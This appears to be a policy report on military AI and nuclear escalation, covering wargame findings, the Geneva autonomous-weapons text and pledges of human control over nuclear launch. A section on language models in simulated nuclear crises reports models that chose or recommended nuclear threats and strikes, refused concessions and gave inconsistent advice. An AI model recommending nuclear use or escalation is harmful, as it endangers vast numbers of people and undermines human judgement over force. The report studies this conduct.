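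Schneider and colleagues describe the players as overconfident. This is debatable for teams that had the weapon, because the briefing said it had a high probability of success and they may have believed it. The teams without the weapon are better evidence, because just over 30 per cent of them included a cyber attack on Other State's nuclear command in their second plan, although nothing in their briefing suggested they could carry one out. Players also tended to emphasise the weapon and downplay the weakness, even though the designers described both in nearly the same words.

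Mutual vulnerability offered some protection at first. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of teams with only the weapon used it, and teams that were also vulnerable used it about half as often. By the second scenario this caution had disappeared. A pledge not to hack nuclear command systems would have to hold in a crisis like that one, and Schneider and colleagues warn that states may find such a norm hard to agree on. They also recommend building command networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, which requires no agreement. Such networks are harder to disable, so an attacker would be less sure of success and have less reason to try.

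### How weakness encouraged delegated and automated launch

No team with only the weakness used nuclear weapons, but many teams responded to a weakness by predelegating launch authority or automating retaliation, which makes accidents more likely. Some planned to announce these measures so that Other State would see no point in attacking their command network.

One team authorised lower-level commanders to launch nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, so a hack alone would be enough to start a nuclear war. Another team wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own if the state suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

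Governments may also find automatic retaliation attractive because it could make their nuclear threats more credible. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), experiments in Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) indicate that reducing human control may have this effect. A threat to retaliate is easier to believe if no leader can lose their nerve, but that also means no leader can stop the launch if the system is wrong.

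Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically strong, to give cyber capabilities every chance to affect the outcome. They doubt that a real one could do so much unless a state had built a highly centralised command system with few backups. The weapon's strength makes the restraint of the teams with a weakness more impressive, but it also means we can't use the game to estimate how often real leaders would have a weapon that justified so much confidence.

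The designers also removed much of the confusion that Acton worries about by telling teams with a weakness what Other State's weapon would do, and no team experienced an actual attack. The game is therefore good evidence against the idea that knowing about a weakness pushes leaders to fire first, but it did not test how they would respond to an ambiguous intrusion or a sudden loss of communications.

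### Cyber and physical attacks with the same effects

The players who thought hacking was less escalatory than bombing were right about how the public sees most targets. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in a survey experiment, published in 2019 and described earlier on the political-science website Good Authority. Almost 1,100 Americans, recruited online, read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. The type of weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the damage varied. When a cyber attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent of respondents supported airstrikes in return. Support was 55 per cent for a conventional attack with comparable consequences and 62 per cent for a nuclear one.

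If people judged attacks only by their effects, these figures would be about the same. Kreps and Schneider suggest that Americans may find it hard to imagine a cyber attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, or that hacking is less frightening because it involves no visible explosion and any deaths come days later. The attacker is also harder to identify. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of the same question, describes the cause as unclear and notes that cyber terrorism and conventional terrorism produce similar psychological reactions.

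Other experiments also found restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports on crisis games and a survey of 800 people recruited online. In the survey, 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation and 18 per cent chose a more escalatory offensive response. Kreps and Schneider mention similar evidence that American officials in crisis games were more likely to ignore a cyber attack than to answer it with military force.

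This restraint lowers the chance that a hack of a power grid will lead to a shooting war, but it may also encourage attackers. Assuming that the same restraint extends to nuclear systems would be dangerous. Respondents in Kreps and Schneider's survey were judging an attack on infrastructure that had already done its damage, whereas a government that loses part of its nuclear command network has to worry about what the attacker will do next. Even for infrastructure, the difference was only 13 percentage points, and two-fifths of respondents were still willing to bomb a country in response to a hack.

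### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In two studies from 2026, language models took the place of the human players. Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur, and no model chose to make concessions or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. One model that was passive in open-ended games became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. War on the Rocks notes that commentators drew sweeping and opposite conclusions from these games, which Payne had presented more cautiously. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, asking each version of the question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended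 a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 per cent of answers. Almost all of these were threats, and the model most inclined to recommend actual use did so 1.9 per cent of the time. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, so an official who asked twice could easily get different advice. Both studies bear on the decision-support systems that SIPRI and Kimball worry about, but not on drones that select targets. A rule on autonomous weapons would not cover a program that recommends a course of action to a general.

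### What games can show about real leaders

Thomas Schelling, a strategist who planned many war games for the US government, said that human players come to see the scenario as real or possible. They still know that nobody will die, however, and Lin-Greenberg warns that low stakes and compressed timelines can make players take more risks than they would in a real crisis. If so, a real cabinet might be more hesitant to use a cyber weapon than these teams were. But real leaders also face fear, exhaustion and political pressure that a three-hour game can't reproduce.

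The games also differ from reality in how decisions are made. The teams in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* had to agree on a plan, which sometimes restrained their most aggressive members. One player, acting as head of state, wanted to use nuclear weapons and reported being "overruled and impeached". An American president can order a launch without anyone's agreement and, on Blair's timeline, may have about seven minutes to decide.

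For these reasons, the differences between groups deserve more trust than the rates themselves. If players are generally more reckless than real leaders, that should affect teams both with and without a cyber weapon, so the gap between them may still be informative. The designers of the second scenario had already brought both states to the edge of nuclear war, so the 9 per cent of teams that used nuclear weapons in it is not a forecast. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, cautions against using games that simulate combat to answer questions about deterrence or escalation, because political questions require different information from military ones. The games by Lin-Greenberg and by Schneider and colleagues avoid this problem because they were designed to study escalation.

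Lin-Greenberg's finding matches Russia's two responses to Turkey in 2015 and the American response to Iran in 2019. After Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million, Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyber attack instead of an airstrike. There is no comparable public record of one nuclear power disabling another's nuclear command during a crisis. The conclusion about drones is therefore more secure than the one about cyber weapons, even though it rests on about a twentieth as many players.

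None of these experiments varied whether a rule was in force. They show how strong the temptation to break a rule might be, but not whether a prior promise would weaken it. Researchers could test this fairly easily by rerunning the second scenario of *Hacking Nuclear Stability* and telling half of the teams with the cyber weapon that both states had publicly pledged never to attack nuclear command systems. If those teams used the weapon nearly as often as teams did in the original game (82 to 92 per cent), there would be little reason to expect such a pledge to restrain states once an invasion had begun.

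## The autonomous-weapons text negotiated in Geneva

The closest thing to an international rule on autonomous weapons is a set of draft provisions that a United Nations expert group adopted in Geneva on 4 September 2026. The provisions are not binding and are meant to keep attacks within the law of armed conflict. Some might also slow a clash between nuclear powers, but that depends on wording that the negotiators weakened or deleted in the final days.

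### How the talks produced a text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. They discussed autonomous weapons informally from 2014 to 2016, then handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems). For years its members could not agree on what kind of outcome they wanted. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, their proposals ranged from a binding treaty to no new legal measures. Human Rights Watch (2025) blames the consensus rule, which it says India, Israel, Russia and the United States exploited to block proposals for treaty negotiations.

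In 2023 the parties gave the group the more modest task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let it draft provisions without settling whether they would become a treaty or a voluntary code. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that he revised a "rolling text" after each round. On the last evening he stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that allowed the group to adopt its report after midnight and still date it 4 September.

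### What changed between December and September

Negotiators began the final year with the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and delegates' statements show how the adopted version differs from it.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted version |
|---|---|---|
| Making and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" from it | Removed |
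| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Law that attacks must follow | All international law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", as delegates quoted it |
| Ethics | Commanders should give "due regard" to ethical considerations | Removed |
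| Weapons that change their own mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Missing, according to France |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Recommended for significant changes | Missing, according to France |

The chair made one of these cuts himself, removing the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. On 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" in that paragraph because it sounded like treaty language (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Replacing it with "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the loss.

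Other cuts came in a closed session at the end, according to *The Washington Post*. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* and *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relay its account. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and the editing moved too fast for small delegations to follow. The two countries' diplomats removed a requirement that autonomous weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and another that a person check certain military targets identified by AI before a strike. Austria complained more generally that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute".

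Neither of those two requirements is in the December draft, so negotiators apparently added them during 2026. The adopted version therefore lost less from that draft than the news reports suggest, but it did lose provisions that would have been useful for reducing nuclear risk.

### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a human sets the parameters of the target beforehand, or if it damages only objects. Explaining the final wording in a session on 4 September, the chair said that whether a system counts depends on its capability, not its designers' intent. A weapon that picks its own targets from a category counts, but one sent against a specific group of targets that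 its users identified, such as a particular formation, apparently does not.

By that test, the text would probably not cover the drones in Operation Spiderweb. It would cover a weapon programmed to search a stretch of ocean for any submarine, which would be a much greater threat to a second-strike capability. But it would not cover an unarmed drone that only finds the submarine and reports its position, because that drone is not a weapon. A crewed ship could then fire the torpedo, and the drone and ship together would threaten the submarine almost as much as the autonomous weapon would.

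The text barely addresses two of the four paths to nuclear use. It has no provisions on intrusions into computer networks. Nuclear launch is outside the scope of a convention on conventional weapons, and the General Assembly took up AI in nuclear command separately in resolution 80/23. The text could therefore reduce nuclear risk only by preventing attacks on nuclear forces and their warning systems or by slowing clashes between automated forces.

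The draft leaves out software that finds targets for people to attack. Fakti, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the US military used an AI system to help find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If humans gave the orders to fire, none of those attacks involved an autonomous weapon as the draft describes it, but the pace would leave little time to consider how an opponent might interpret each strike.

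### What the prohibitions would rule out

The December draft would bar states from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully. It would also bar them from using weapons whose effects they cannot "anticipate and limit" to the extent humanitarian law requires. ICRC (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that existing law may already prohibit some opaque systems. If machine learning lets a weapon change how it functions after activation, its users may be unable to predict or explain what it does, and the weapon may be indiscriminate by nature. Keeping such weapons out of a crisis would make accidental escalation somewhat less likely.

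However, these prohibitions would not stop a reliable weapon whose use could raise the risk of nuclear war. For example, a swarm of underwater drones that can find and sink missile submarines far out at sea would comply if it targeted only warships, with no civilians nearby, and did exactly what its users expected. It would also give the submarines' owner a strong reason to put nuclear forces on alert.

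The draft could be read to count nuclear retaliation as an effect of the attack, one that would kill far more civilians than a stray torpedo. But nothing else in the draft suggests that the negotiators had escalation in mind, and a state that plans counterforce attacks would be unlikely to accept a reading that made them unlawful.

### Human judgement and limits on a mission

The December draft relies on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep autonomous weapons within the law, but it does not define how much control is appropriate. In March 2026 the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations rejected that as too weak. By September the American and Turkish delegations were referring to "control and human judgment". In that order,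 "human" may apply only to the judgement, so a state could argue that software may exercise some of the control.

States also differ on what the requirement means in practice. Türkiye stated for the record that the requirement does not mean constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants each state to decide what form human control takes.

A rule requiring a person to approve every attack would restore the pause that disappeared in RAND's war game. The Geneva text does not require this, and the person it does involve is there to assess legality. An officer might correctly conclude that a radar is a military target without considering whether destroying it would look like the start of a nuclear attack. But someone who has to check a target may recognise what it is and stop to ask a superior. For nuclear risk, the requirement for human target checks was therefore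 one of the more serious losses in September.

The December draft also says that states should limit what an autonomous weapon may do between human decisions by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements. Neither France nor Human Rights Watch lists these limits among the provisions that negotiators removed, so the final version probably keeps them in some form. However, Panama complained that the final version lacks some guidance on applying human judgement in practice.

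The cap on engagements could do the most of these measures to slow a clash. A time limit alone would help less, because two automated fleets could do most of their damage to each other in minutes. If a navy sent out 40 armed boats and allowed each two attacks in six hours, the fleet could make at most 80 attacks before a human had to authorise more. But 80 attacks would be more than enough to start a war, so the cap would have to be much lower to reduce the risk of escalation significantly. The draft sets no numbers, and if every target is a warship, humanitarian law gives a commander little reason to choose a low cap.

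A state could reduce entanglement by keeping its autonomous weapons away from an opponent's mobile launchers and the waters where the opponent's missile submarines patrol. The draft would allow this but does not require it. Its clause on area is meant to reduce harm to civilians, so it gives states little reason to keep autonomous weapons out of an Arctic patrol zone where there are no civilians.

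### Switching weapons off and keeping them to their orders

Under the December draft, states should ensure that an autonomous weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner" and/or has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The ability to deactivate weapons would be valuable after an accidental clash. A government that had sunk a ship by mistake could recall the rest of its drones, and the other side would be more likely to believe its assurances if the attacks stopped.

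The words "and/or" weaken the clause considerably. A weapon that disables itself after ten hours would comply even if nobody could reach it before then. Recall also needs a working communications link, which an enemy in a serious conflict would try to jam. Underwater drones are even harder to recall because seawater blocks most radio signals. The clause would probably work best in a tense confrontation before major fighting, when the links still function.

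The limit on self-modification is more closely connected to nuclear weapons. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its "mission parameters" without human intervention, including by learning as it operates. That would make it harder for a drone sent to watch missile launchers to start attacking them. Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters in the last public session, hours before adoption. The following week, France listed limits on such changes among the elements that were missing and needed more discussion.

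If the clause returns, its effect will depend on how states interpret Türkiye's comment. Türkiye understood the paragraph to permit autonomous functions within parameters a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Self-protection is one of the most likely ways for two automated forces to start fighting. If each side's boats may fire when they detect an attack, one false detection could lead both fleets to open fire, even if no system changed its orders.

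The provisions on testing would help prevent errors like that. Under the December draft, states should test weapons in realistic simulations, train their operators and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They must also have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have violated humanitarian law. If a drone sinks the wrong warship during a war, that may not be a violation, and the draft does not require states to explain the mistake to the country that lost the ship.

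### Lawful targets and encounters in peacetime

Nuclear forces are generally lawful targets in war, and stricter humanitarian rules would not necessarily change that. In August 2026, an ICRC working paper (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". This category includes tanks, warships and missile launchers, but not a bridge or warehouse that becomes a target because an army is using it. The proposal would probably protect many civilians, but it would still allow autonomous weapons to target missile submarines and warning radars, which are also military by nature.

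Humanitarian law also applies mainly during armed conflict, and the most useful time to prevent escalation is before one begins. Armed drones from two countries may follow each other around a disputed island for weeks without fighting. If one then fires, that shot may start the armed conflict. Provisions on testing and legal review would apply earlier, because states test and review weapons before deploying them, but the limits on attacks offer little guidance for a peacetime patrol.

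The narrower legal scope of the September version therefore matters. The December draft required compliance with international law generally, which would include the law of the sea and the United Nations Charter's rules on when states may use force. Those rules are the most relevant to a confrontation that has not yet become a war. States must obey them whatever the Geneva text contains, but the September version no longer connects them to the design and control of autonomous weapons.

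### The American and Russian objections

Russia holds that humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons. Its delegate told the September preparatory meeting that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions. He also argued that the weapons have large advantages and could reduce the harm done in war.

The United States presented its concerns as a matter of legal accuracy. On 3 September its delegate said the text should state existing legal principles correctly and clearly mark anything that is not already law, because countries are party to different treaties. After the adoption, the United States praised the result and said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply.

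Pakistan, the Red Cross (ICRC) and Austria replied to these arguments during 2026. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, said in March that states should judge a safeguard by whether it meets present challenges, not by whether its wording already appears in humanitarian law. The Red Cross wants new measures as well as a restatement of old ones. It accepts in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that existing law restricts these weapons, but says this law "does not provide all the answers". Austria warned against leaving the details to a "myriad of national approaches".

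Austria's objection is the most relevant to nuclear risk. If every state decides privately when its drones may fire, an opponent has to guess whether an attack was a malfunction or an order. A common rule would make this easier to judge, even if the rule were not especially strict.

The objections also have a military basis. A drone that can operate without a radio link is harder to jam, and one that doesn't wait for approval can fire first. A state that gave up these advantages would want to know that its rivals had done the same, but observers can rarely tell from outside whether a person is controlling a drone. Inspecting the software would expose closely guarded secrets.

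US domestic policy already includes some of the provisions the United States resisted in Geneva. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. According to the *Washington Post* account that 谭 relays, several of the directive's provisions resemble those deleted from the international text. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but by late September the government had not published a new version. While it rewrites the directive, the government has an obvious reason to keep the old provisions out of an international agreement.

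Varella connects the American position with a dispute over the company Anthropic, whose terms prohibit the use of its AI model in fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. The US government pressed Anthropic to change its terms and, when the company refused, designated it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that frontier AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The government's position in the dispute is consistent with American diplomats' rejection of "human control" in Geneva a few weeks later, but does not prove why they rejected it.

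China welcomed the September report and said it supported continued development of rules within the convention. It asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" but did not say whether the result should be binding.

### What states agreed in November 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the year before the CCW's Review Conference, which is held every five years. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. By September 2026 Human Rights Watch counted 76 such states, of which 70 were parties to the CCW. That is 55 per cent of the parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough to open negotiations.

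The General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, has gone further. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another in October 2026 with 163 states in favour. The Red Cross describes the October resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions do not bind states, and supporting a general call is easier than accepting a particular text. This helps explain why 163 is so much larger than 76.

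States arrived at the Review Conference on 16 November with different aims:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Campaign groups wanted a protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).
- The United States had asked in September for a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings and subgroups on legal and technical questions.
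- Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions".
- India favoured further deliberation and wanted states to exchange experience of applying the principles they had already agreed.
- France was willing to negotiate an instrument but said it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus.

Early on 21 November, nations agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028 (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, via WFTV). Under the new two-year mandate, the expert group will develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol (Anews).

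The conference's Swiss president said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so participants settled on "develop". Yeni Şafak took this from the French-language Swiss broadcaster RTS, so "develop" and "elaborate" probably both translate *élaborer*. The president did not name the delegations in that account. RTS reported that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, also lists Israel as an opponent. About 100 countries supported binding rules.

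The verb "elaborate" lets states write a text while continuing to disagree about its status, much as they had since 2023. "Negotiate" would have implied that they had accepted the goal of a treaty and were now working out its terms. There was some progress, since the group must now produce an instrument instead of elements for one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was still open. But any party can still block such an agreement in 2028, and a voluntary text would also need everyone's consent.

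The consensus rule lets states delay decisions as well as block them. At the opening of the final expert session, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on the understanding that outside organisations would not accuse states of anything. Russia said that if they did, its agreement would be void and the group would have to reconsider the matter. In November, procedural disputes prevented the conference from conducting any review of how states were implementing the convention.

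### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of a ban could leave the CCW and write their own treaty, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Supporters could negotiate in the General Assembly, where no single state could veto the result. Panama also suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of parties to call for a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties in favour of negotiations would be enough to request a conference, but adopting a protocol there would probably still require consensus.

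A strict treaty on autonomous weapons might be worth adopting for the sake of civilians. The Red Cross cites the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as evidence that bans can work. A strict treaty could influence what arms companies sell, give campaigners a standard to hold other governments to, and lead some armies to decide against buying autonomous weapons.

The case is much weaker for nuclear war. A clash that could become nuclear would involve the United States, Russia, China or another nuclear power, and a treaty they had not joined would not restrain their drones. It might restrain American allies fighting alongside American forces, but Japan and South Korea both told the September meeting that they want to keep the major powers in the process, and neither seems likely to join a treaty that the United States rejects. Pakistan has argued for stronger safeguards, but it would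 have little reason to accept limits that India had not accepted.

Moving the talks would also have a drawback if it ended the work in Geneva. Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and India warned against parallel sets of rules. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but also prefers to stay within the CCW. But a credible threat to leave gives the majority some leverage, because the states that insist on consensus would lose their veto if the talks moved.

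A modest limit that the United States, Russia and China all observed would reduce nuclear risk more than a complete ban among states with no nuclear weapons. Good candidates would be a cap on engagements or a common understanding of when drones may shoot in self-defence. The September text is some evidence that these countries can agree on wording, but there is less evidence that they will agree on wording that constrains them.

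### The case for putting nuclear stability on the agenda

The Geneva group worked within the purposes of the CCW, which concern the harm that weapons do to soldiers and civilians. The General Assembly took a wider view in resolution 78/241 of December 2023, expressing concern that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and lower the threshold for conflict. It also asked for outside views on the problem.

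The Arms Control Association's *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* (2024) makes the case for considering strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first in a crisis. Its main concern is that a large swarm able to find submerged submarines or mobile intercontinental missiles could frighten their owner into raising alert levels. The association also worries about unauthorised attacks. A drone assigned to watch a missile launcher might strike it, or a central AI system might send a mistaken order to a whole strike force.

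The association wants a binding ban on weapons that fight without continuous human supervision. It also recommends that the General Assembly call on all states to keep "uninterrupted human control" over any autonomous weapon that might take part in an attack on nuclear forces. States would keep these weapons separate from AI systems that assign missions. The association also made recommendations on nuclear launch.

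The second proposal deals well with accidents, since a human controller could stop a drone that had begun to attack the wrong target. It would do less to prevent deliberate attacks, because a state could still order a swarm to destroy an enemy's mobile missiles as long as people supervised it. The enemy would therefore have the same reason to fear a disarming strike. The proposal is easier to negotiate than a rule placing nuclear forces off limits, because no government would have to give up a target.

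Negotiators could add such a rule to the clause in the December draft that calls for limits on the types of targets autonomous weapons may attack. The clause could prohibit attacks on missile submarines, mobile nuclear launchers, command posts and early-warning radars. Negotiators would need to define each category, and states whose launchers carry both conventional and nuclear missiles would have an incentive to claim protection for all of them. Submarines are simpler because only some carry long-range nuclear missiles, but a drone may be unable to tell which kind it has found.

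The association's proposal, though, would be much stricter underwater than it first appears. A drone following a submarine at depth cannot maintain a dependable radio link, so it cannot remain under uninterrupted human control. In practice, the rule would forbid armed drones from hunting missile submarines autonomously. That would protect the part of a nuclear arsenal that governments most rely on to survive a first strike. It would also stop the United States, Russia or China from building a weapon that could threaten the others' submarines, and each of them can veto the proposal in Geneva.

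## Pledges of human control over nuclear launch

Governments have dealt with automated nuclear launch outside the Geneva talks, mostly by publicly promising that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said so in some form. None of these statements is legally binding. Some cover only the final decision, while others also cover the warnings and advice that lead up to it.

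### What governments have promised since 2022

The United States promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a "human in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to telling a president that an attack is under way. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) quotes the US pledge and recommends that every other nuclear power adopt it.

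All three governments repeated the commitment in October 2025, in the *Explanation of vote* (2025) that France delivered for the group at the United Nations. The American commitment had thus continued after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president.

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a significant step for two rivals, but the wording is narrower than the three Western states' wording. A government could keep this promise and still let software detect an attack, assess its severity and recommend a response.

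Trump and Xi reached a vaguer understanding in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, no written statement released after the talks included this. The understanding covers far more decisions than the 2024 one, but the 2024 affirmation is still the better commitment for nuclear launch, because "involved" is weaker than "control" and the two governments have no text to consult if they remember the conversation differently.

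India told a United Nations committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, 2026). India also said it was ready to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a legal agreement with other states.

States without nuclear weapons have pressed for more. At a conference in early December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their declaration mentions early-warning systems as well as command and control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

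### What General Assembly resolution 80/23 asks for

The most detailed international text on the subject is resolution 80/23, which Mexico introduced and the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs:

- It "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications until they have eliminated nuclear weapons.
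- It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that command systems containing AI will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. They should also voluntarily tell relevant forums how they put this into practice.
- It calls for work on common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums.
- It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session.

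The resolution is not binding, although it uses the word "demands". It is broader than the US–China affirmation because it covers the whole command system, not only the launch decision. Its first paragraph also applies to systems without AI, which matters because a decades-old launch system built on simple fixed rules could remove human control as completely as a modern one. The second paragraph calls for published policies only on systems that include AI, so a state could comply with it without saying anything about older automation.

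### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for it

All nine nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution or abstained. The vote is reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) and in an analysis by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Most of the reasons for the states' votes come from statements made when the Assembly's First Committee considered the draft.

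| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text says too little about the benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | The resolution is premature, and nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None given in the committee's sessions of 30 October and 3 November |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-armed states, according to RSIS |
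| India | Abstained | The subject needs more discussion, and AI might improve command systems |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omits other nuclear risks from AI and differences in how states run their forces, according to RSIS |

The Western objection has some basis, but it is a weak reason to vote against the resolution. The preamble recognises that AI could help to verify disarmament but does not mention possible benefits in nuclear command, where software that correctly identified false alarms could make an accidental launch less likely. Switzerland complained that the text could have covered more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but still voted in favour. Australia, an American ally, also wanted more balance and voted in favour. Japan, another ally, had a similar concern and abstained.

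The United States also objected more broadly to international rules on AI. On the same day, it voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, though it had supported a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Washington said the new text risked creating a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. This objection cannot explain the British and French votes, because neither country opposed the companion resolution. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct. This is plausible, since the nuclear resolution calls for them to publish doctrine on one of the most secret parts of their armed forces, while a pledge they word themselves lets them decide what it requires.

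Russia made the most substantial criticism. Its delegate said that states had no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", so any commitment would be open to many interpretations (automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025)). Supporters of stricter rules partly agree. Switzerland said the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons specifically, and Kimball also notes the lack of agreed definitions. They disagree with Russia about what to do next. Russia wants the nuclear-armed states to talk first, which could mean waiting indefinitely, since Kimball says those states have not yet held sustained discussions on how each would apply the principle.

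In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt, which voted in favour, complained that the sponsors had already given up much of their ambition in order to win over the nuclear-armed states and had gained nothing by it. India, explaining its abstention at the same meeting, said that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons, which shows that the vote had little to do with the basic principle of human control.

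### What software can do before a human decides

On Blair's timeline, warning teams and the president each have only a few minutes. Software could assess the sensor data, estimate the enemy's intentions and draw up options. The president would still decide, but almost entirely on the basis of information produced by software.

Warning software is hard to test because nobody has data from a real nuclear exchange, so developers would have to train it largely on simulations. The Arms Control Association warns that a program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks may learn patterns that exist only in the simulations, then mistake a conventional strike for the beginning of a nuclear one. An enemy could also tamper with the training data. The association adds that an attacker who had done this might become too confident that the other side's warning system would fail. The same kind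 of confidence made the cyber weapon dangerous in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*.

Advice on targets is a separate problem. Kimball worries that commanders will choose from a menu of options generated by an algorithm and overlook anything not on it, such as a diplomatic approach. In a conventional war, planning software might recommend bombing a command post because it fails to identify that the enemy also uses the post to control nuclear weapons. No pledge about nuclear launch would apply to the decision to bomb it, even though that decision could start the escalation.

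The US military already uses AI in its nuclear headquarters. The head of Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help analyse large amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The boundary between informing a decision and making one is therefore already a practical question, although using AI this way does not mean that software assesses missile warnings or recommends launches.

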